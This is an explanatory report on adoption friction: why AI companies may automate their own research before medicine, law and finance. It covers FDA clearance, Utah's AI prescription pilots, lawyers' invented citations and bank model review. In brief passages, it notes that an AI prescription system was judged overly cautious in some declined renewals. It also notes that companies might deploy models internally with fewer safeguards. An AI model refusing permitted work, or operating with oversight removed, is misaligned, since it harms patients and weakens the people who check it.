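# Why AI companies adopt AI faster than medicine, law and finance

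## What is adoption friction, and why does it affect which work is automated first?

Adoption friction is everything that delays or limits the routine use of an AI system once it can do the work: rules, liability, purchasing, integration, trust and habit. The adoption lag is the time between when a system can do a task and when people routinely use it for that task. This lag varies widely between workplaces. A hospital may need a regulator's clearance, a signed contract, a connection to its patient records and several months of staff training before its doctors use a new system. Researchers at the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, often work with a new model before anyone outside can buy it.

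Forecasts of automation often start from what AI systems can do, but several researchers and forecasters have argued that adoption friction also matters. They think AI companies could automate their own research before AI takes over much of medicine, law or finance, even if research is harder to automate. The order matters because AI research produces better AI. Some of them expect automated research to lead to transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

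### The parts of adoption friction

The most visible friction in regulated professions, which require a licence and carry legal duties to patients or clients, is the need for permission from a regulator, a professional body or an employer. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the strict requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Even with permission, a doctor or lawyer may hesitate to use a system because of liability. The professional usually answers for a wrong diagnosis or a false citation, even if software produced it.

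Purchasing covers budgets, security reviews, tenders and contracts. Integration means connecting a system to the records, tools and knowledge that a job depends on. It can be slow even where no regulator is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so a model can't learn it from documents. They also note that privacy rules may stop a healthcare provider from sharing its data with an outside supplier.

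Trust in a system depends on its record. The Mozilla Foundation's *In 2025 AI adoption will continue to lag innovation* describes software that takes notes on patients and sometimes fabricates content. Clinicians and engineers have to solve such problems together, which slows adoption. People also need retraining to learn what a system does well and rearrange their work around it. Electrification is the standard historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

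These delays overlap, so the adoption lag is usually shorter than their sum. A hospital can negotiate a contract while a regulator examines the product, but it cannot train nurses on software it has not installed. When two delays overlap, removing the shorter one may not bring routine use any closer.

The word "routine" also matters in the definition, because people can try a system without relying on it. According to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

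### Internal deployment and AI research

AI companies avoid many of these delays by using a model themselves before they sell it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, examined this practice in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025). The paper defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". External release makes it available to customers or the public.

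The same model can be more useful inside the company that developed it than outside. Staff get it earlier, and the company can use it for its own work, including developing the next model. The company could also connect it to internal code and computing clusters, and might run it with fewer safeguards. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do. Stix and colleagues had little public evidence about internal practice and presented the weaker safeguards as a possibility.

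AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The fullest breakdown comes from a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In the resulting report, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, include data collection, new algorithms and training procedures, better hardware, and tools for models to use. They divide the core work between two jobs:

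- Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power.
- Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, make programs more efficient, and build datasets and simulated environments.

Nearly all of this work happens on computers that the company controls, except mainly for chip manufacturing. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks from engineering, through running experiments and generating ideas, up to strategy and leadership, and they expect the higher-ranked tasks to be harder to automate. "Automating AI research" can therefore mean anything from having AI do the coding to removing people altogether.

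Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that the lower rungs account for most of the progress. His May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* describes the field as a loop in which people enlarge a working system, see what breaks, repair it and enlarge it again. Clark put the chance of AI development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Fortune, 2026). Clark's forecast and OpenAI's target mainly concern what AI will be able to do, while the argument from friction concerns how long people take to use a capability once it exists.

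### The argument and its origin

In numbered form, the argument runs as follows.

1. When an AI company has a model that can do AI research, its staff can put the model to routine use almost at once.
2. When a model can do the work of a regulated profession, members of that profession cannot put it to routine use for a long time, because of the frictions described above.
3. This difference in adoption lag is longer than any extra time that developers need to make a model capable of AI research.
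4. AI companies will therefore automate AI research before regulated professions automate their own work, even if research is the harder task.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which is easy to overlook. If models learn to do medicine ten years before they learn to do AI research, a long lag in medicine cannot put AI research first. The conclusion also does not establish that transformative AI is near. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* objects that a system able to do a researcher's entire job could do most other jobs too.

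Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an early version of this argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He is also an AI investor, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). His central claim is "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research". His reason has more to do with the nature of the work than with institutions. AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, test them in code and interpret the results, all without robots or a biology laboratory.

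Much later in the same essay, in a passage about economic growth after AI has surpassed humans, Aschenbrenner allows that "arcane regulation might ensure lawyers and doctors still need to be human". Economists object that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back everything else. Aschenbrenner replies that his claim about automating AI research covers only one small part of the economy. AI research could already be automated while people still got ordinary haircuts and society had not yet worked out how to introduce AI elsewhere. He also argues that if AI research is easier to automate than biology, AI could improve explosively before the world has had any warning from AI-designed bioweapons.

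*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, depicts this contrast. In early 2026 a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its model Agent-1 internally and improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. Late that year the US Defense Department starts buying more from OpenBrain, but "integration is slow due to the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process". No licensed profession is involved in this delay. In January 2027 OpenBrain keeps the stronger Agent-2 for its own research. The scenario is evidence only of what its authors expected, and in July 2025 they added about a year and a half to their median forecast for an AI that can do all of a company's coding.

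That same April, Stix and colleagues argued that because researchers are the "scarcest and highest-value labor" in an AI company, a company that can automate them may gain more from using a model privately than from selling access to it. This is a motive for adoption, which is separate from friction. Hospitals also have strong reasons to save doctors' time, but those reasons do not shorten a regulator's review.

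Toner and colleagues then described the "dual advantage" of researchers at AI companies. These researchers know the models they build, so they can choose tasks that suit a model's strengths and avoid its weaknesses. AI research is also the work that model developers know best, so they build and test models with it in mind. One company employee at the workshop, for instance, was using internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training later models. Aschenbrenner had made much the same point in a footnote in 2024. Familiarity with a model shortens the adoption lag, because people need less retraining and have grounds to trust it, while building models for AI research makes them capable of that work sooner. AI research could therefore be automated first partly because developers aim at it, even if doctors and lawyers faced no unusual friction.

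Some workshop participants expected a delay between heavy automation inside AI companies and large effects elsewhere, because a system might need new data or some trial and error before it worked well in another field. Clark makes a related point using Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process, and gives drug trials as an example of a slow step.

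Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that institutions determine the pace, so AI will transform the economy over decades however fast its methods improve. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) repeats the argument that human and organisational change will limit the speed of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

### A simple model of the order

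The reasoning fits in one line:

date of routine use = date of capability + adoption lag

Suppose AI becomes able to review legal documents in January 2026, and law firms need four years to adopt it. Suppose AI becomes able to do AI research only in January 2028, and AI companies need one month to adopt it. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Work | AI can do it | Adoption lag | Routine use |
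|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | January 2026 | 4 years | January 2030 |
| AI research | January 2028 | 1 month | February 2028 |

AI companies automate research almost two years before law firms automate legal review, although the research capability arrived two years later. In general, the harder task is automated first if the extra wait for its capability is shorter than the difference between the two adoption lags. Here that difference is three years and eleven months, so research would still come first if its capability arrived any time before December 2029. The order would reverse if law firms took less than two years and one month to adopt the legal review capability.

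The date when AI becomes able to do a job is the hardest quantity in the model to establish. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the US bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the exam favours recall of subject matter, a strength of language models, and is weak evidence of whether a system can practise law. Anyone who dates the capability from the exam will therefore count as adoption lag some time when the system could not yet do the job. Such errors exaggerate friction, most of all in professions where mistakes have serious consequences and a system must be reliable before it counts as able to do the work.

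The model is safer to apply to single tasks than to whole occupations. A law firm might let AI sort incoming requests by area of law years before it lets AI prepare a court filing. An AI company might let AI write experiment code long before it lets AI choose what to study.

A regulated user may also face the same lag with each new model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model appears every January and that law firms take four years to adopt each one. In January 2030 the firms start using the 2026 model, while staff at the AI company start using the 2030 model. A year later the firms move to the 2027 model, still four years behind. If AI progress speeds up in the meantime, the gap in what the models can do grows even though the lag stays at four years.

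Later rounds may well be shorter, because a firm can keep its contracts, its data connections and much of its staff training. If firms had to repeat only a one-year approval, they could eventually trail by one year instead of four.

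## What slows the adoption of AI in medicine?

A hypothetical tool that helps emergency doctors in US hospitals find blood clots in the lungs illustrates the delays in medicine. One version reads chest scans, and the other reads only the text of a patient's record and suggests diagnoses to the doctor. Both models are finished, but before selling them, the developer has to find out whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear them.

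### Whether the tool is a medical device

Software generally counts as a medical device under US law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. The agency's current reading of that exemption is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January 2026. Exempt software has to meet four conditions:

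1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The version that reads scans fails the first condition. The text version might meet all four, but the urgency of a lung clot counts against it. According to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, software that estimates future heart risk from blood pressure, smoking history and laboratory results can be exempt, whereas software that predicts an imminent event is a device. A version for patients would be a device too, because the exemption covers only tools for professionals.

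The January guidance relaxed one rule. Since 2022 the FDA had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list. Developers complained that they had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines recommended only one treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" where only one option is clinically appropriate, meaning that it will not regulate such software although it has the authority to. It has not defined "clinically appropriate", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency could also change its mind and regulate the software of developers who relied on this policy.

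### Clearance and updates

An AI system that reads medical scans needs the FDA's permission. The agency's targets for review time count only the days it spends on an application, not the time a company takes to answer its questions.

| Route | Devices | FDA target | Usual total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on sale | 90 days | About five months |
| De Novo | New, with low or moderate risk | 150 days | About a year |
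| Premarket approval | Highest risk | 180 days, or 320 with an expert panel | About a year, after clinical trials |

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, often with tests on stored scans and no clinical trial, so the review itself would probably take months rather than years for the clot detector.

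Updates raise a different problem, because the FDA clears a particular version. A developer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the developer could retrain the clot detector on scans from a new machine and release the update without another application. Training it to detect a second disease would probably require a new application. Replacing the model with a much more capable one is hard to fit into such a plan, because the developer has to describe the change in advance. Medicine can therefore face part of the adoption lag again with each generation of models.

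The rules for devices built on generative AI are unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Under the proposed framework, the FDA would consider how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. Some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Until the FDA settles these questions, developers have to guess what evidence it will want.

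The European Union gives developers less room to avoid review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products. Getting one often takes more than a year. Devices that need such a certificate also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by its safety laws, but the device rules still apply.

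### From clearance to routine use

Even after the developer is allowed to sell the clot detector, a hospital has to decide whether to buy it. US privacy law, chiefly the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, lets a hospital share identifiable records with a supplier that helps it care for patients, but the two must first sign a contract limiting what the supplier does with the data. To train its next model on the records, the supplier will usually need to remove identifying details or get further permission.

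The hospital's security staff, lawyers and clinicians then examine the product. Its engineers connect the detector to the scanners and the record system so that warnings appear where doctors already look. Someone also has to decide who responds to warnings overnight.

Hospitals also have good reason to test a tool on their own patients. Epic, a leading US supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which was easy to integrate because it came with the record system. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

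Arranging payment for an AI tool can take longer than getting it cleared by regulators. Medicare, the federal insurer for older people, pays hospitals a fixed sum for most inpatient stays, so a hospital must absorb the added cost of a tool unless the tool saves money elsewhere or qualifies for an extra payment. In outpatient care, doctors usually need a billing code to be paid for using a tool. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, in April 2018. The American Medical Association's billing code for such tests took effect almost three years later, in January 2021.

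Malpractice law gives doctors another reason for caution. A patient who sues generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is what a competent doctor would have done. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this rule to AI advice. A doctor who follows usual practice is mostly safe, even if the AI correctly recommended something else, but one who departs from it on the AI's advice and harms a patient may be liable. The safest course is therefore to use AI to confirm decisions the doctor would have made anyway, which wastes much of the value of a system that outperforms doctors. The incentive would reverse if relying on such systems became usual practice, but the first doctors to rely on them would have to risk liability.

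### Who may practise medicine

Even after the FDA clears a device for sale, the device cannot legally practise medicine, because US states reserve diagnosis, treatment and prescribing for licensed people. A doctor must earn a medical degree, complete a residency (supervised hospital training) and pass national examinations, and a state board can take the licence away. These laws are written for human applicants. Software cannot complete a residency, and a board cannot discipline it as it would a doctor.

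Some devices can reach a conclusion alone, such as IDx-DR, which gives a result without a specialist reading the retinal photograph, though a health professional acts on that result. Prescribing is harder to hand over to AI because state and federal laws limit it to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House in January 2025, would let AI prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA cleared it.

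Utah has allowed AI prescription renewals through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which officials waive particular state rules for a company that accepts their conditions. In January 2026 the AI health company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there for $4 each. The state had agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Three other companies, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI, have since received permission for prescription pilots.

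| Company | What the AI may prescribe | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Before sending for the first 250 requests in each drug group, afterwards for the next 1,000, then by sample |
| Legion Health | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs for stable patients | Before sending for the first 250 renewals, afterwards for the next 1,000, then random monthly checks |
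| Nolla Health | First prescriptions and refills of acne treatments for the skin | Before sending for the first 100 patients, daily afterwards for the next 500, then a weekly sample |

Doctronic's system cannot prescribe controlled substances or change a treatment. Legion's doctors must agree with more than 98% of renewals before the company can complete the first stage, and more than 99% before it can complete the second (PYMNTS, *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*). Nolla's pilot, which began in the autumn, goes further because no doctor has previously prescribed the drug to the patient. Its system chooses among treatments pre-approved by the company (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). August AI, which plans to renew routine prescriptions, had not begun its pilot by early October.

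Only Doctronic has produced much data. In the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of the cases under review, and the first doctor to check agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company's better-known figure, 97%, is the share of renewals that at least one of two doctors approved. The doctors were Doctronic's own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still checking every renewal before it went out.

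Later figures from Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals are less favorable. From January to September, people made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. Utah has asked ten volunteer clinicians to examine Doctronic's results. About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

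Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and 11 of its members, worried about side effects and drug interactions, called for a halt. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found no public evidence that the system could access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, including one for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. The researchers also reported that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require patients to use private arbitration. Utah has been stricter with Nolla. The state AI policy office's agreement with its partners, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm.

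A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might be a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's case, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's experience suggests that officials can waive licensing rules quickly when they want to, but it has not yet shown that AI can prescribe at scale without a doctor's approval.

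### MAI-DxO and the limits of simulated cases

The strongest evidence that AI can do more in medicine than it is currently used for comes from Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. An earlier version prompted a language model to act as a panel of doctors. For example, one member kept a list of possible diagnoses, another chose tests, and a third looked for mistakes. The panel started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions or ordered tests until it was ready to give a diagnosis.

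King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that this system solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20%, but they were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines, textbooks or help from colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*).

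Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a later study, which the company published in *Science*. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians again worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI reports scores of 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians. The emergency cases matter more for everyday medicine, since few patients have diseases as unusual as those in the journal's cases.

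Simulated cases leave out much of the job. Real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves or arrive unconscious. A doctor examines them, notices that they look worse than an hour ago, and often treats them before the diagnosis is certain. A generalist in a hospital can also call a specialist. In the 2025 test, a second language model supplied the answers, and it invented plausible results for any test that the original case report did not mention. Published cases also tend to end with a definite diagnosis, so they provide little evidence of how often a system would order needless tests for healthy people.

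Like GPT-4's bar exam result, these scores do not show that the system can do the whole job, but they make it hard to argue that the quality of the models is all that slows adoption in medicine. A text-based version that advised doctors and showed its reasoning might qualify for the decision-support exemption, which would leave clinical evidence, integration and liability as the main obstacles. Microsoft is developing a healthcare model with Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, and plans to deploy it there first, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. Mayo's doctors, like the staff of an AI company, would start with a system that their own organisation had helped to build.

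### Why note-taking spread faster

AI note-taking tools, or scribes, listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical record, which the doctor corrects and signs. Surveys find that most doctors use AI, but that use includes this kind of paperwork as well as diagnosis. A scribe that only writes down what happened is generally not a medical device, because its maker does not intend it to diagnose or treat anyone.

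The Permanente Medical Group, which employs doctors in northern California, introduced AI scribes in October 2023. Within ten weeks, 3,442 of its doctors had used them. By the end of 2024, 7,260 doctors had used them in about 2.5 million patient visits, according to *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that the scribes saved 15,791 hours of documentation, which works out at only about 22 seconds a visit. In August 2024, the wider Kaiser Permanente organisation announced that it was offering a scribe at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices.

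AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, spread quickly even though they needed privacy contracts, purchasing decisions and connections to the record system, so those steps do not always take years. Scribes did not need FDA review or a new billing code. They also relieved doctors of a chore that many dislike, whereas a diagnostic tool may challenge their judgement. But comparing scribes with diagnostic tools exaggerates the effect of regulation, because drafting a note is easier than making a diagnosis and a doctor can spot many of the errors within minutes.

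The boundary between the two kinds of tool is also moving. Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the report (Hardian Health, *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*). Developers can therefore add some diagnostic help to paperwork tools without FDA clearance.

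### What the barriers protect

The sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance, and many patients' care already depended on it by the time outside researchers measured how many cases it missed. Premarket review is meant to find such failures earlier. So is local testing, because a model that works well on one hospital's patients can work badly on another's. Some of the time these steps take is therefore not adoption lag.

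Licensing and malpractice law make someone accountable for mistakes. When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain to a board or claim against the doctor's insurance. When an automated system makes the same mistake, the developer, the supervising doctor, the pharmacy and the state may blame one another. A renewal can also give a doctor a chance to notice changes in a patient's circumstances. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' medical circumstances have often changed after six months.

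Delay harms patients too. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Pavelle has a product to sell, and the pilot has not shown that it prevents any of those deaths. But a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets because they can't get an appointment is at risk, and neither FDA reviewers nor courts hearing malpractice suits against cautious doctors are likely to count that harm.

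## What slows the adoption of AI in law and finance?

Rules on who may give legal advice slow the adoption of AI in law, as does the lawyer's personal responsibility for whatever reaches a client or a court. Law has no equivalent of the FDA's device clearance, so a lawyer who works alone can draft a contract with a new model on the day of its release. In finance, banks do most of the checking themselves, and how much they check depends on what they want the AI to do.

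### Who may give legal advice

US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practice law, though people may represent themselves. Definitions of legal practice vary, but they usually include applying the law to a particular person's situation. A company can publish a general guide to divorce, but it may break the law if its program tells a particular user how to contest custody. Having a licensed lawyer check the program's advice and take responsibility for it mostly removes this risk, which gives developers a reason to sell tools to lawyers instead of competing with them.

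Courts have not settled whether bans on practising law without a licence apply to chatbots. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 filings (Kalish 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Nippon seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

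OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that helps people without lawyers, and that it lacks the knowledge and intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tools. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* points out that the Illinois statutes refer to a "person" who practises without a licence. The complaint therefore targets OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot. Kalish thinks a 1917 Illinois law against corporations providing legal services would have fitted the case better, but Nippon did not rely on it. The case was still pending in October 2026.

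The bans can also deter companies without a lawsuit. Colin Rule, who runs an online dispute resolution company, left one market after a single letter from a state bar, according to Thomson Reuters' *AI impacts unauthorized practice of law*. Nobody records the products that companies abandon for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What lawyers must do when they use AI

The American Bar Association publishes model conduct rules that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how those rules apply to generative AI. To meet their duty of competence, lawyers must understand a tool's limits and check its output, more thoroughly for riskier tasks. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter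 is not enough. Senior lawyers must set a policy on AI and supervise how their staff use it.

Before a firm can use a new tool on client matters, it has to find out whether the supplier keeps client data or trains on it, and some clients will want to discuss the answer.

States have begun to address AI in their rules of professional conduct for lawyers. Colorado was the first, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*, and its changes took effect in January 2026. California's first draft would have required lawyers to verify every AI output, as LawNext reported in *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The State Bar of California's revised version, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would require professional judgement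 about outputs in general and strict verification only of cited legal authorities. Public comment on the revised version closed in August.

The revision makes a large practical difference, because a lawyer who uses AI to sort 50,000 emails would gain almost nothing if they had to read every email anyway. Either version is harder to apply to agents. California's Supreme Court had asked for guidance on them, but the draft never mentioned "agentic AI", according to Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. Lawyers would have to work out from general rules how to supervise a system that takes dozens of steps on its own.

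### Invented citations

The first well-known failure was *Mata v. Avianca*. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and they stood by the brief even after the court questioned whether the decisions existed. In June 2023 the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal data company. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reported that a separate British list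 had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

Most of these cases did not end with a lawyer being punished. Of the US entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers, and many decisions contain only a warning. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Where a court ordered payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest sum about $110,000, including some awards of legal fees. A few lawyers have received much harsher penalties. Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer on 24 November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

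US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and filed accurate briefs. But the threat of sanctions has not kept AI out of legal work. Courts mainly punish lawyers for failing to check AI output and for hiding their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

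Lawyers still have to check the output of specialist AI tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in 2024 tests of legal research systems, between 17% and 33% of answers contained hallucinations. Newer systems may well do better, but in April 2026 another appeals court dealt with false citations from a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product built for the legal profession.

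### Ownership and hourly fees

Most states also bar nonlawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees, so that investors cannot influence the legal advice. Colorado's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that restated the ownership ban and restricted payments of legal fees to outsiders, according to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *OARC Update May 2026* (2026). Under such rules, an AI company cannot buy a law firm, give it the newest model and keep the profits. Law firms also cannot sell shares to investors to pay for technology, so the partners have to borrow or give up some of their income.

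Many law firms also have a weak incentive to save time, because they bill by the hour. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to three hours, a firm that charges $400 an hour earns $1,200 instead of $4,000. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. The firm can still profit from AI by taking on more work or charging a fixed price, but it has to change its business first. Firms that already charge fixed fees or take a share of the damages keep the savings from the start, as do companies' own legal departments.

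### Places that have loosened the rules

Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership of law firms in 2021. By 2025 it had licensed more than 100 firms with outside owners, including one owned by the accounting group KPMG. Utah opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020 that allowed outside ownership and let people or software without a law licence provide legal services. It later tightened the conditions, and many participants left. Both programmes began before ChatGPT, and many of the new firms sold ordinary legal services under different owners, so the programmes are weak evidence of what AI companies would do with the same freedom.

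England and Wales have gone further. Non-lawyers may own law firms there, and anyone may give general legal advice, because the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The client must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law. Named solicitors answer for its work, so the regulator did not have to decide whether software can be a lawyer.

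Colorado still bans the unauthorised practice of law but has limited its enforcement. In September 2025 the office that regulates the state's lawyers adopted a policy of not prosecuting some developers of legal-help tools. IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, calls the policy the first of its kind. The policy binds only that office, so a developer could still face a private lawsuit like Nippon's.

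### How a bank checks a model

A bank that relies on a faulty formula to predict defaults can make thousands of bad loans before anyone notices. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on this danger, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and a third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The basic procedure remains. For a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, it works roughly like this:

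1. The bank enters the model in an inventory, with enough detail for others to understand its risks.
2. The developers test it on data that they did not use to build it, such as loans from a later period.
3. Independent reviewers examine the design and data and compare the predictions with what borrowers actually did. They need enough authority to force changes, and they normally finish before the bank first uses the model.
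4. After launch, the bank monitors the results. If the economy or the mix of applicants changes, it may have to adjust or rebuild the model.

The third step is harder when the bank buys the model, because the supplier may keep the code and training data secret. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the design and check the results. As with medical devices, a significant update can lead to another review.

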